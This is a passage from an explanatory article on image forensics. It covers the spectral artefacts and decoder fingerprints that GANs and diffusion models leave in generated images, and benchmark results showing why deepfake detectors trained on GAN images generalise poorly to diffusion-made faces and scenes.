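This gives $(a+b,\; a-b,\; a+b,\; a-b)$, which is two copies of the original spectrum. The third entry, which belongs to the highest frequency in a row of four pixels, is now as strong as the overall brightness, even if the original row was a flat grey. Because an image doubles in both width and height, each doubling produces four copies of its spectrum.

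The filter has to remove the unwanted copy and keep the original. Weights of $[\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12]$ fill each gap with the average of its neighbours. If the row wraps around at the ends, the result is $[a, \tfrac{a+b}{2}, b, \tfrac{a+b}{2}]$, and its transform is $(2(a+b),\; a-b,\; 0,\; a-b)$. The third entry, which measures the fastest wave, is now zero. The fourth entry always mirrors the second in a row of real numbers, so it is not an unwanted copy.

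However, a generator learns its filter weights, and small errors in them leave part of the copy behind. With weights of $[0.45, 1, 0.45]$, the flat row $[100, 100]$ becomes $[100, 90, 100, 90]$. Its transform is $(380, 0, 20, 0)$, so the remaining stripe is about 5% as strong as the overall brightness. A well-trained generator leaves a much weaker stripe, but in the same place in every image.

Some generators instead enlarge the grid by repeating each value, which gives $[a, a, b, b]$. The third entry of the transform is then always zero. This layer has the opposite weakness, because later layers have to supply the finest detail.

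Ricker and colleagues list three explanations for why training does not correct these errors, and note that researchers have not reached a consensus. Some researchers blame upsampling. Others blame a bias in convolution layers, whose small filters cannot set their response to each frequency separately. In a filter with weights $[c, 1, c]$, for example, the single number $c$ determines the response at every frequency. A third group argues that the discriminator gives the generator too little information about fine detail.

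One experiment supports upsampling as the cause of the spectral artefacts. According to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed the artefacts with a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer, which should not have worked if convolution layers made them unavoidable. A missing grid therefore does not rule out a GAN.

### Ten generators compared on bedrooms

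Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs, so differences in subject matter could not explain differences in the spectra. They averaged 10,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels from each generator.

| Generators | Family | Grid in the average spectrum | High frequencies compared with real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
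| ProGAN, StyleGAN, ProjectedGAN, Diffusion-ProjectedGAN | GAN | Strong | Too strong |
| Diffusion-StyleGAN2 | GAN | Strong | Not raised |
| DDPM, IDDPM, ADM | Diffusion on pixels | Almost none | Clearly too weak |
| PNDM | Diffusion on pixels | Almost none | Somewhat too weak |
| LDM | Latent diffusion | Clear, but weaker than in GANs | Partly too weak, partly too strong |

The researchers also used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to measure how much information the traces carry. Using either pixels or frequencies, whichever worked better for each generator, it separated real from generated images with an average accuracy of 90.9% for the GANs and 63.1% for the diffusion models. Guessing would give 50%. Switching from pixels to frequencies helped most for LDM, raising accuracy from 56.6% to 73.0%, which fits the visible grid in LDM's spectrum.

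Diffusion models also upsample, inside the network that estimates the noise, so upsampling alone does not produce a strong grid. The training target may explain the difference. Squared error directly penalises a diffusion network for any stripe in its noise estimate, and later denoising steps can correct some of the remaining errors. A GAN's generator learns to remove a stripe only if the discriminator responds to it. LDM fits this explanation because an adversarially trained decoder produces its final pixels. Ricker and colleagues also suspect the decoder, though it is not the only difference between LDM and the other four.

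These ten generators date from 2017 to 2022, and the results are best read as a baseline for newer models.

### Why diffusion images lack fine detail

All five diffusion models had too little power towards the high end of the spectrum. To find out where it went missing, Ricker and colleagues followed ADM through its 1,000 denoising steps and compared the spectrum at each stage with that of real photographs:

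$$\text{error}(f) = \frac{S_{\text{fake}}(f)}{S_{\text{real}}(f)} - 1$$

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and −0.5 means that half the power is missing. The error was large and positive at first, because the image was pure noise. It was smallest about 10 steps before the end and then turned negative, mainly at high frequencies. The close match at that point is partly accidental, because the images still contained visible noise that made up for missing texture.

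The last denoising steps are hard because the network has to separate faint noise from real detail. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at step 10 has a standard deviation of between 5 and 6 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, comparable to skin texture. If texture and noise at some fine scale both vary by 5 levels, the estimate with the least squared error removes half of each fluctuation as noise, so the estimated clean picture has only half the power of the real texture at that scale. An ideal sampler would restore the rest over many small steps, but a real one takes a limited number of steps with imperfect estimates. Consistent with this, Ricker and colleagues found a smaller deficit when they used more sampling steps.

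They attribute the problem largely to the way training weights the noise levels. If the fresh noise in each sampling step has variance $\beta_t$, a common choice, the full probabilistic derivation multiplies the squared error at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\beta_t}{2\,(1-\beta_t)\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

This weight is about 0.5 at step 1, 0.07 at step 10 and 0.0055 at step 500. An error at step 10 would count about 13 times as much as one at step 500. The simple loss that most developers use weights both equally, which improves the overall look of the pictures but worsens the finest detail. IDDPM and ADM, which add a little of the full loss, came closer than DDPM to the spectrum of real images. They differ from DDPM in other ways too, so this comparison is weak evidence for the explanation.

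Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, also report that the gap between generated and real images grew from low to high frequencies and arose near the end of denoising. They worked largely with older generators and again used ADM to study the denoising steps, so their result adds little evidence about current models.

In a more direct test from September 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues continued training DeCo and PixelGen, two recent models that generate pixels directly, with an added adversarial loss (*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, 2026). Control versions received the same extra training without that loss. Across 30,000 images, the control version of DeCo had a power spectrum slope of $\alpha = 2.59$, compared with about 2.19 for real photographs. If both spectra start at the same power, the generated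 images have about 40% as much power as the photographs after a tenfold rise in frequency.

The adversarial loss brought DeCo's slope to 2.24, closing most of the gap. The share of power in the top half of the frequency range rose from 2.1% to 3.9% for DeCo and from 3.9% to 6.4% for PixelGen. Since the architecture and the sampler stayed the same, the loss function must account for much of the deficit. The experiment does not show whether the weighting of noise levels matters more than squared error itself.

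It also shows that diffusion models won't necessarily keep producing images with too little fine detail. Developers increasingly add discriminators to diffusion models to improve quality or speed. ALADDIN, for example, uses one for one-step face swapping. Images from such models may have spectra closer to those of GAN images.

Diffusion models train without a discriminator, but not all of them show the high-frequency deficit. Ricker and colleagues found too much high-frequency power in images from ADM trained on ImageNet. They suggest that using fewer sampling steps, 250 instead of 1,000, might explain this, but in their own test on bedroom images, fewer steps made the deficit larger. Stable Diffusion's images had more power than real ones at every frequency, possibly because the two sets showed different subjects. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that all 11 models it tested produced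 scientific figures with more high-frequency energy than real ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all high frequencies alike. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examines the highest frequencies, where the power of real photographs keeps falling. In images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, the power falls and then rises. The same rise appears in images that have only passed through an autoencoder. Generated images can therefore have too little ordinary fine detail but too much power at the finest scale.

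### Fingerprints

A camera's sensor leaves a faint noise pattern that can link a photograph to the device. Generators leave something similar. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, looked for these fingerprints in GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, using about 1,000 images from each. They subtracted a denoised copy from each image and averaged what remained, the residual $r$, in two ways. One was the power spectrum. The other was the autocorrelation, which measures how similar the residual is to a shifted copy of itself:

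$$R(\Delta m, \Delta n) = \big\langle\, r(m,n)\; r(m+\Delta m,\, n+\Delta n)\, \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over all positions. The striped row from earlier, $[100, 90, 100, 90]$, has the residual $[5, -5, 5, -5]$ around its mean. Shifting the residual by one pixel gives an average product of −25, and shifting it by two gives +25, so the autocorrelation shows a pattern that repeats every two pixels. The spectrum and the autocorrelation contain the same information, but some patterns are easier to see in one than in the other.

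Corvi and colleagues found traces in every generator they studied. Some recent models had only weak peaks in the spectrum, but most of these still showed a regular pattern in the autocorrelation. Models with the same architecture left similar traces. For instance, the traces of Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, which both generate images autoregressively from a learned codebook, were closely related.

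The enlargement factor of a latent diffusion model's decoder seems to determine where peaks occur in the frequency spectrum of its images. When the decoder turns each point of the compressed image into a block of 4 by 4 pixels, any small difference between positions within the block repeats every 4 pixels, which produces peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. Corvi and colleagues found peaks at these frequencies in two models with a factor of 4, and at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel in a third model with a factor of 8.

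A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels can also come from JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The bedroom photographs that Ricker and colleagues used were all JPEG-compressed, and Corvi and colleagues found that diffusion models trained on them reproduced the JPEG pattern. Models trained on ImageNet, where the pattern was barely visible, did not. The model with a factor of 8 was trained on church photographs from the same collection as the bedrooms, so its peaks may also partly reflect JPEG compression. The two models with a factor of 4 give clearer evidence of the decoder's role.

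### The latent decoder as a shared source

Newer generators still leave grid patterns in the frequency spectra of their images. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) measured the energy at regularly spaced frequencies in 1,000 uncompressed images from each of several popular systems. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of a separate set of real images. The table shows the share of each system's images that exceeded this threshold.

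| Generator | Peaks from a pattern repeating every 8 pixels | Peaks from a pattern repeating every 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

The two columns overlap because a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels also repeats every 16. The peaks vary widely in strength, even between two versions of Flux. Most neural detectors in the same study did not depend on the peaks.

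Real photographs passed through an autoencoder without any diffusion also showed peaks, though fainter ones. Several other results also suggest that the autoencoder leaves traces. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied photographs with one inpainted region and attributed 97.3% of the spectral change outside that region to encoding and decoding. *SPAE* (2026) compares the spectra of compressed images generated by a diffusion model with those of compressed images that an encoder made from real photographs. In ordinary autoencoders, the spectra were nearly identical apart from small differences at high frequencies. The decoder therefore receives much the same input in both cases and probably adds much the same traces.

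Lin and colleagues also tried their adversarial training on two latent models, PixArt-α and SANA, but it added almost no high-frequency power to the images. When they changed PixArt-α's compressed image directly, the fine detail in the pixels responded 3.5 to 11 times more weakly than it would in a model that generates pixels. In a latent model, the diffusion network determines what the picture shows, but the decoder largely controls the finest texture.

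The decoders in latent diffusion models resemble GAN generators, and some share components with them, which weakens the contrast between GAN traces and diffusion traces. *VFM-VAE* (2025) describes a decoder whose upsampling unit is adapted from StyleGAN-T, a text-to-image GAN, with a fixed blur added to suppress checkerboard patterns.

The decoder's role also affects what a trace can prove. A LoRA file that teaches Stable Diffusion a particular person's face normally changes the denoising network but not the decoder, so thousands of customised models should share the same decoder traces. A model with a new decoder may lack these traces. A genuine photograph also carries them if someone has run it through an autoencoder.

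The decoder may matter less in some newer designs. *SPAE* also tested autoencoders with a much richer compressed representation. In these, the generated representations had less power than the encoded ones at middle and high frequencies, so the diffusion model's own errors may become more visible in the final image.

### Spectra of forged faces

The spectra of bedroom images are a poor guide to those of portraits, because aligned faces look so alike that even the average spectrum of real ones has a distinctive shape. Chen and colleagues averaged the spectra of about 3,000 faces from each method in DiffusionFace and compared them with real portraits.

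| Method | Average spectrum |
|---|---|
| Latent diffusion without a prompt, image-to-image editing, inpainting, DiffSwap | Noticeable artefacts |
| DDPM, DDIM, PNDM | Differences at high frequencies |
| P2, Stable Diffusion from a text prompt | Closest to real faces |

DDPM, DDIM, PNDM and P2 all generate pixels directly, so the absence of a grid in their images is consistent with the results on bedroom images. Ricker and colleagues found the same division among models trained on the portrait collection FFHQ. Latent diffusion left a grid, while P2 and a smaller version of ADM did not.

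The clean result for Stable Diffusion with a text prompt is more surprising, because image-to-image editing with the same model left artefacts. The difference may come from how Chen and colleagues prepared the images. They resized every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and rotated, scaled and shifted faces that were not centred, which mainly affected pictures made from text. Uniform resizing moves a grid's peaks to the same new frequencies in every image. Aligning each face by a different amount moves the peaks by different amounts, so they blur away in the average. The individual pictures may therefore have contained a grid before alignment.

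Inpainting has more possible sources of traces than the other methods. *Order within Chaos* (2026) identifies three in its theoretical analysis. The autoencoder weakens the camera's sensor noise across the whole picture, and the denoiser produces too little fine variation inside the mask. At the edge of the mask, the method joins newly generated content to a noised copy of the original, and the difference in their statistics can leave a seam after decoding. On a face with a replaced mouth, the seam would run across the skin around the lips.

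Edits that rely on inversion can also lose detail. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) reports that images made this way have too little high-frequency energy, though its test datasets include cell microscopy and shoes rather than portraits.

A lack of high-frequency detail is harder to measure in faces because the real portraits are often not original camera files. Corvi and colleagues found that some generators matched the spectrum of the FFHQ photographs well, but noted that those photographs had been resized, which removes fine detail. StyleGAN3, designed to prevent upsampling errors, also came close to the real spectrum. In images of other subjects, nearly every generator differed from real photographs at middle and high frequencies, and many reproduced diagonal detail poorly.

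### Traces outside the spectrum

Eye alignment is an easy trace to check. StyleGAN's usual face model learned from aligned portraits, so its faces have their eyes at nearly the same pixel coordinates. In an overlay of several unedited StyleGAN profile pictures, the eyes coincide while the hair and backgrounds blur. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from pictures with varied framing, so the eye position in their portraits varies much more. The alignment comes from the training photographs rather than the GAN, so a diffusion model trained on the same portraits, such as P2, should place the eyes just as regularly. Cropping or shifting the picture removes the clue.

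Generated faces can also vary too little, because of mode collapse in a GAN or strong guidance in a diffusion model. An investigator examining a network of 500 fake accounts might notice the similarity, but it doesn't help determine whether a single photograph is fake.

A single picture can contain errors of lighting and geometry. Corvi and colleagues summarise earlier findings that GAN faces may have eyes of different colours, irregular pupils or implausible reflections in the eyes. For diffusion models, they cite Hany Farid's 2022 work on inconsistent shadows, reflections and lighting in DALL·E 2 images. The suggested cause is that these models learn from flat images and have no explicit 3D model of objects and light, which is also true of ordinary GANs. Such errors depend more on the generator's quality than on its type, and they have become rarer as generators have improved. A face swap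 or a small edit also keeps much of the original photograph's lighting and geometry, so it contains fewer of these errors.

### What survives compression and resizing

Most of the spectra above come from images that had not been altered after generation. Social networks resize and compress uploaded pictures, which degrades the finest detail most. Corvi and colleagues applied blurring, sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression to Stable Diffusion images and measured the autocorrelation again. In most cases they could hardly relate the new pattern to the original. Strong JPEG compression hid the generator's pattern completely.

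The peaks a decoder leaves are especially vulnerable to JPEG compression, which leaves its own pattern of 8 by 8 blocks, with peaks at the same frequencies as a decoder that enlarges by a factor of 8. Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed images for this reason, and they expect simple JPEG compression would defeat their test. The high detection rates in their table therefore don't apply to pictures downloaded from a social network.

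Resizing an image moves the peaks in its spectrum. If a website shrinks an image to 75% of its width and height, a pattern that repeated every 8 pixels now repeats every 6, and a program that checks only multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel will miss most of it. Shrinking also removes the highest frequencies. When an image shrinks to half its width and height, detail at 0.2 cycles per pixel moves to 0.4 and remains, but detail at 0.4 would move to 0.8, above the limit of 0.5, so a proper resizing program filters it out.

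JPEG compression and shrinking remove fine detail from real photographs too, so a shortage of fine detail becomes a weaker sign that an image is generated. Differences at middle frequencies should last longer, since ordinary processing changes them less. Corvi and colleagues argue that detectors should use these frequencies as well as the highest ones.

Some traces survive moderate processing. After JPEG compression, a detector that Ricker and colleagues had adapted to diffusion images lost only 2.4 percentage points of AUROC on average, although its detection rate on ADM images at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 99.7% to 47.1%. Visible errors such as mismatched eyes or a shadow in the wrong direction are much larger than a few pixels, so they remain after compression as long as the face is big enough to show them.

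## Why detectors trained on GAN images miss diffusion images

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so they can use only the traces those examples contain. Older detectors were trained on fakes from GANs or early face-swapping programs. Some also recognise images from GANs outside their training data, but they miss most diffusion images.

### From one GAN to others

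In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognize objects in photographs, and trained it further with fake images from a single generator, ProGAN. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes the training set as 720,000 images, half of them photographs of 20 kinds of object and half ProGAN images of the same kinds of object.

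During training, the program blurred and JPEG-compressed images at random. This step was critical, probably because it damages the faintest traces and makes the network rely more on sturdier patterns, which different generators are more likely to share. The detector recognised images from GANs it had never trained on. When Ricker and colleagues later tested it, its AUROC was 98.7% on StyleGAN and 94.8% on ProjectedGAN. Its developers suggested that the image generators of the time shared some systematic flaws, which is consistent with the grid patterns that upsampling leaves in many GAN images.

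Detectors already had trouble with unfamiliar fake faces before diffusion models became common. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested leading detectors on images from unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar photographs and processed images, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

### Five detectors on ten generators

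Ricker and colleagues tested five published detectors on bedroom images from the same five GANs and five diffusion models they had used to compare spectra. Two were versions of the Wang detector that differ in how often their training images were blurred and compressed. Two were versions of a 2021 successor by Gragnaniello and colleagues, one trained on ProGAN images and the other on StyleGAN2 images. The fifth, by Mandelli and colleagues (2022), combines several networks and was trained on images from a more varied set of generators. Each test used 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

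| Detector | AUROC, GANs | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, GANs | AUROC, diffusion | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, more blur and compression | 97.4% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 9.0% |
| Wang, less blur and compression | 95.7% | 69.1% | 76.6% | 6.8% |
| Gragnaniello, trained on ProGAN | 100.0% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 25.7% |
| Gragnaniello, trained on StyleGAN2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.4% | 25.1% |
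| Mandelli | 80.4% | 29.5% | 61.4% | 2.0% |

The detectors' AUROC was on average 15.2 percentage points lower on diffusion images than on GAN images. The best detector still reached an AUROC of 91.4% on diffusion images, but it caught only about a quarter of them at a 1% false alarm rate.

Suppose a social network receives a million pictures, of which 1% are diffusion fakes, and runs this detector at that setting:

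$$10{,}000 \times 0.257 = 2{,}570 \text{ fakes caught}, \qquad 990{,}000 \times 0.01 = 9{,}900 \text{ false alarms}$$

The network would miss 7,430 fakes, and about four in five of the pictures it flagged would be genuine. If the fakes came from the GANs in the test instead, it would catch 9,970 of them with the same number of false alarms.

Detection rates also varied among the diffusion models. The best detector caught 42.1% of images from the latent diffusion model LDM, but only 5.2% of those from ADM. The grid that LDM's decoder leaves in its images may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also caught 39.1% of images from DDPM, which have almost no grid.

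### The same detectors on faces

Ricker and colleagues also tested three diffusion models trained on FFHQ portraits. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

| Detector | LDM faces | ADM faces (smaller model) | P2 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, more blur and compression | 69.4% / 3.6% | 77.7% / 8.7% | 79.5% / 8.9% |
| Wang, less blur and compression | 71.0% / 3.6% | 81.4% / 8.8% | 83.2% / 9.2% |
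| Gragnaniello, trained on ProGAN | 91.1% / 25.4% | 87.7% / 17.8% | 89.2% / 11.5% |
| Gragnaniello, trained on StyleGAN2 | 67.2% / 2.1% | 89.0% / 17.2% | 91.1% / 18.9% |
| Mandelli | 63.0% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 2.0% | 72.5% / 2.7% |

No detector caught more than about a quarter of the images in any set. The two Gragnaniello versions had very different AUROCs on LDM, 91.1% and 67.2%, so the choice of GAN for training can greatly affect performance. Results on text-to-image systems were generally worse. On Midjourney v5, whose images are not limited to faces, the highest detection rate was 3.3%.

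These face tests include no GAN portraits for comparison, but Lu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards the Detection of AI-Synthesized Human Face Images*, tested published detectors on faces from three GANs and four diffusion models. The real images were photographs from CelebA-HQ. The Gragnaniello detector had an AUROC of at least 99.3% on every GAN, but between 59% and 69% on the pixel-based diffusion methods DDPM, DDIM and PNDM. On LDM, the fourth diffusion model, its AUROC was 99.7%.

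That detector did worse on pixel diffusion models than on all the other generators. This agrees with the evidence that an adversarially trained decoder leaves GAN-like traces. But in tests by Ricker and colleagues, the StyleGAN2 version did worse on LDM faces than on either pixel model, so a GAN-like decoder doesn't guarantee detection.

### Retraining and the asymmetry

Low scores could mean that diffusion images contain few usable traces, or that the detectors had learned to look for the wrong ones. To find out, Ricker and colleagues retrained the Wang detector on their bedroom images, using 39,000 fakes and 39,000 photographs for each generator. Each retrained detector was nearly perfect at detecting images from the generator it was trained on, and this held for the diffusion models too. A detector trained only on ADM images caught more than 90% of the images from each of the other four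 diffusion models at a 1% false alarm rate.

The researchers then trained one detector on all five GANs and another on all five diffusion models, and tested each on the other family.

| Training images | Test images | Average detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five GANs | Five diffusion models | 26.34% |
| Five diffusion models | Five GANs | 94.26% |

Ricker and colleagues suggest that diffusion images mostly contain traces that GAN images also have, while GAN images have conspicuous extra ones. If the two families simply had different traces, detectors trained on either family should rarely catch images from the other.

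Suppose GAN images contain a strong trace A and a weak trace B, and diffusion images contain only B. A network trained on GAN images can separate them from photographs using A alone, so it may not learn B, in which case it will miss diffusion images. A network trained on diffusion images has to learn B, which also lets it detect GAN images. The internal features of the retrained detectors fit this account. The diffusion-trained network represented fakes from both families similarly, whereas networks trained on GAN images, or on both families together, represented the two families differently.

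### The "real" class as a default

Ojha and colleagues offer a related explanation for the original failure. They tested the Wang detector on equal numbers of real and generated images, with its threshold set on ProGAN data, and measured its accuracy on each group separately.

| Source of the generated images | Real images labelled real | Generated images labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
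| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM (latent diffusion) | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion (ADM) | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL·E Mini (autoregressive) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, the detector labelled nearly every image real, photographs and generated images alike, so its overall accuracy was about 52%, close to what guessing would give.

When Ojha and colleagues plotted the detector's internal features, ProGAN images formed one tight cluster, while ProGAN's training photographs, LDM images and a separate set of web photographs were mixed together in another. They interpret this to mean that the detector had learned what ProGAN fakes look like but nothing specific about photographs, so "real" became a "sink class", a default for any image without the traces it had learned.

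A small formula shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the strength of the GAN trace in a picture, close to 1 in the training fakes and 0 in photographs, and suppose the network has learned to output a fake probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(8t-4)}}$$

The detector gives a GAN fake a score of 0.98 and a photograph 0.018. A diffusion image with a faint trace ($t = 0.1$) scores 0.039, about twice as high as the photograph, but the detector still labels it real at a threshold of 0.5. A detector can therefore rank diffusion images somewhat above photographs, giving an AUROC well over 50%, and still miss nearly all of them at its usual threshold.

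Moving the threshold recovers only part of the lost accuracy. When Ojha and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set, which an operator could not do in practice, accuracy on LDM images rose from 51% to 63%. The trace in those images was too weak, or too common in photographs, for a better threshold to separate them from real photographs.

The asymmetry is a problem for the strongest form of this explanation. If a detector always treated another family's fakes as real, a diffusion-trained detector should miss GAN images, yet the one in the bedroom experiment caught 94% of them. Ricker and colleagues therefore argue that the hypothesis holds only "in one direction". Both results are compatible with a weaker form, in which a detector may label images as real when they lack the traces it has learned, and GAN images contain the traces that the diffusion-trained detector learned.

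Ojha and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, and their network failed. They trained it on 400,000 LDM images and 400,000 web photographs, then measured its average precision on GAN images. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are really fake, averaged over many thresholds. The network scored 60.17%, compared with about 50% for guessing when half the images are fake.

Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Ricker and colleagues trained on five diffusion models, four of which leave almost no grid, while Ojha and colleagues trained only on LDM, whose decoder may have left a conspicuous trace of its own that the network learned instead of the shared one. Ricker and colleagues also used bedroom images throughout, whereas Ojha and colleagues trained on varied web pictures and tested on GAN images of different subjects. The asymmetry is therefore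 well supported for diffusion models and GANs trained on the same photographs, but it isn't a general law.

In *GAN or DM?*, Choi and Woo (2025) trained several common networks on faces from various generators. They report that the choice of training fakes strongly affected performance on unfamiliar ones, and that their results contradict the earlier finding that detectors trained on diffusion images generalise better than those trained on GAN images.

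### Detectors trained on FaceForensics++

Many face detectors were trained on FaceForensics++ rather than on GAN portraits. This 2019 dataset contains videos altered with four methods: the original autoencoder program, two graphics methods that swap or reenact a face, and NeuralTextures, which renders new expressions with a learned texture. If these detectors fail to generalise to diffusion images, that is evidence of how detectors built for older deepfakes perform on newer ones, but it is weak evidence about GANs specifically.

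Three collections of diffusion faces provide such tests. The first, DiFF, contains more than 500,000 images made with 13 methods. Cheng and colleagues divide it into faces generated from text, new pictures of a given person, face swaps and edits. They also used it for their test of human judgement.

*Robustness and Generalizability of Deepfake Detection* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents the second collection, DeepFakeFace. It has 30,000 celebrity photographs and three sets of 30,000 fakes: complete images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, faces inpainted with Stable Diffusion, and face swaps made with InsightFace.

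In *Diffusion Deepfake*, Bhattacharyya, Wang and colleagues (2024) filtered two large public collections of generated pictures to get 24,794 face crops from Stable Diffusion and 87,833 from Midjourney. They compared these with FFHQ photographs.

The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on FaceForensics++.

| Collection | Detector | Results by kind of fake |
|---|---|---|
| DiFF | Xception | From text 62%, given person 57%, swaps 86%, edits 59% |
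| DiFF | F³-Net | From text 67%, given person 68%, swaps 81%, edits 61% |
| DiFF | EfficientNet | From text 74%, given person 57%, swaps 82%, edits 57% |
| DeepFakeFace | RECCE | Stable Diffusion 35%, inpainting 52%, InsightFace 63% |
| Diffusion Deepfake | Capsule | Stable Diffusion 48%, Midjourney 45% |
| Diffusion Deepfake | SBI | Stable Diffusion 25%, Midjourney 41% |

The three detectors tested on DiFF had each scored at least 98% on FaceForensics++. All of them did best on diffusion face swaps, perhaps because two of the four methods in their training data were also swaps. The kind of forgery may therefore matter as much as the generator. RECCE did poorly on fakes from InsightFace's swapper, which researchers usually class as a GAN, so old detectors can also miss fakes that don't come from diffusion models.

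The results from *Diffusion Deepfake* are harder to interpret. In the same tests, SBI scored only 58% on FaceForensics++, where it should have done well, and CADDM, another detector trained on that dataset, scored 50%. Something other than diffusion must have reduced these scores, perhaps the way the researchers cropped or resized the faces. Capsule's results are more informative because it scored 80% on FaceForensics++. But it scored only 61% on Celeb-DF, an older collection made with autoencoders rather than diffusion.

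Training on diffusion images does not necessarily help a detector recognize diffusion faces. Cheng and colleagues trained Xception, F³-Net, EfficientNet and DIRE, a detector designed for diffusion images, on either FaceForensics++ or DiffusionForensics, a collection of diffusion images of mostly general subjects. They then tested each version on all four parts of DiFF. In all 16 comparisons, the version trained on DiffusionForensics did worse. On faces generated from text, for example, Xception's AUROC was 21% after training on DiffusionForensics and 62% after training on FaceForensics++. Subject matter and the type of manipulation evidently outweighed any benefit from a shared model family.

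### Failures between diffusion models

Petrželková and Čech (2024) ran a more direct test in *Detection of Synthetic Face Images*, using FF5, a small collection of face images. Its fakes come from two GANs, two diffusion models and the commercial program FaceApp, whose technology is undisclosed. One of the diffusion models, Realistic Vision 5.1, is a customised version of Stable Diffusion with the same architecture. They trained a ResNet-50 on one generator at a time and tested it on the others, always with FFHQ photographs as the real half of the data. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

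| Training fakes | Realistic Vision | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ProGAN | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 100% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51% | 100% | 54% | 49% |
| ProGAN | 49% | 61% | 100% | 50% |
| StyleGAN | 48% | 48% | 66% | 94% |
| All except the generator tested | 58% | 84% | 79% | 52% |

The detectors did almost as badly on other generators from the same family as on generators from the other family. The ProGAN detector did better on Stable Diffusion than on StyleGAN. Diffusion-trained detectors were close to guessing on GAN faces, so the asymmetry found with bedroom images did not appear.

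The last row shows that more varied training data helps unevenly. A detector trained on Realistic Vision and three other sources reached 84% on Stable Diffusion, but swapping the two generators gave only 58%. Results on StyleGAN stayed near 50% even when the training data included ProGAN.

FF5 is a harsh test because it is small. It has about 1,700 images from each diffusion model, 80% of them for training, compared with 39,000 fakes per generator in the bedroom experiment. The cross-generator training also used no blur or compression. Detectors trained on a larger and more varied set might have generalised better. But the test is lenient in that all its photographs came from FFHQ, and Petrželková and Čech expect lower accuracy on unfamiliar photographs.

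They also ran published detectors on the Realistic Vision faces. The Wang detector had an accuracy of 48.3%, as expected for a detector trained on GAN images. But HiFi, which was trained on diffusion images, scored only 44.2%, and a detector trained on Stable Diffusion scored 70.0%. A plain ResNet-50 trained on a separate part of the Realistic Vision set scored 99.5%, so these faces were easy to detect for a network trained on images from the same generator.

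DiFF shows that detectors can also fail when only the kind of diffusion forgery changes. Cheng and colleagues retrained Xception on each of the dataset's four parts separately and measured its AUROC on all four.

| Training fakes | From text | Given person | Swaps | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text | 93% | 87% | 35% | 23% |
| Given person | 88% | 99% | 37% | 33% |
| Swaps | 23% | 24% | 100% | 10% |
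| Edits | 81% | 79% | 71% | 100% |

Detectors trained on faces generated from text also worked well on new pictures of a given person, and vice versa. Both types are complete generated images. A detector trained on face swaps failed on every other type. Training on edited faces worked best overall, perhaps because that part of the dataset combines several kinds of input and so is more varied.

A detector can perform as poorly on an unfamiliar GAN as on a diffusion model. In tests by Ricker and colleagues, the Mandelli detector had an AUROC of 59.4% on ProjectedGAN, lower than its score on three of the five diffusion models.

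### Customised versions of Stable Diffusion

Even a detector trained on Stable Diffusion has to handle images from the many versions of the model that users have made. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, counted more than 3,000 versions on two sharing websites in February 2024. They chose 16 that improve the look of pictures without changing their subject. Eight were LoRA files, and eight were fully retrained versions of the model.

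The researchers trained seven detectors on images from Realistic Vision 1.4, itself a customised version of Stable Diffusion, then tested them on 1,000 images from each of the 16 versions. The images covered many subjects, and the prompts were the same for every version. Recall, the share of fakes a detector catches, fell for every detector, with average losses ranging from 19.69% to 53.92% of the original value.

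A simple classifier that uses only an image's frequencies lost the least, with recall falling from 88.8% to about 71%. Abdullah and colleagues found that the customised models left spectral traces similar to those in the training images, as would be expected if they share a decoder. Ordinary convolutional networks lost the most. A detector based on the method of Ojha and colleagues, which uses features from a large pretrained vision model, caught 93.9% of the original fakes but only about 54% of those made with LoRA files.

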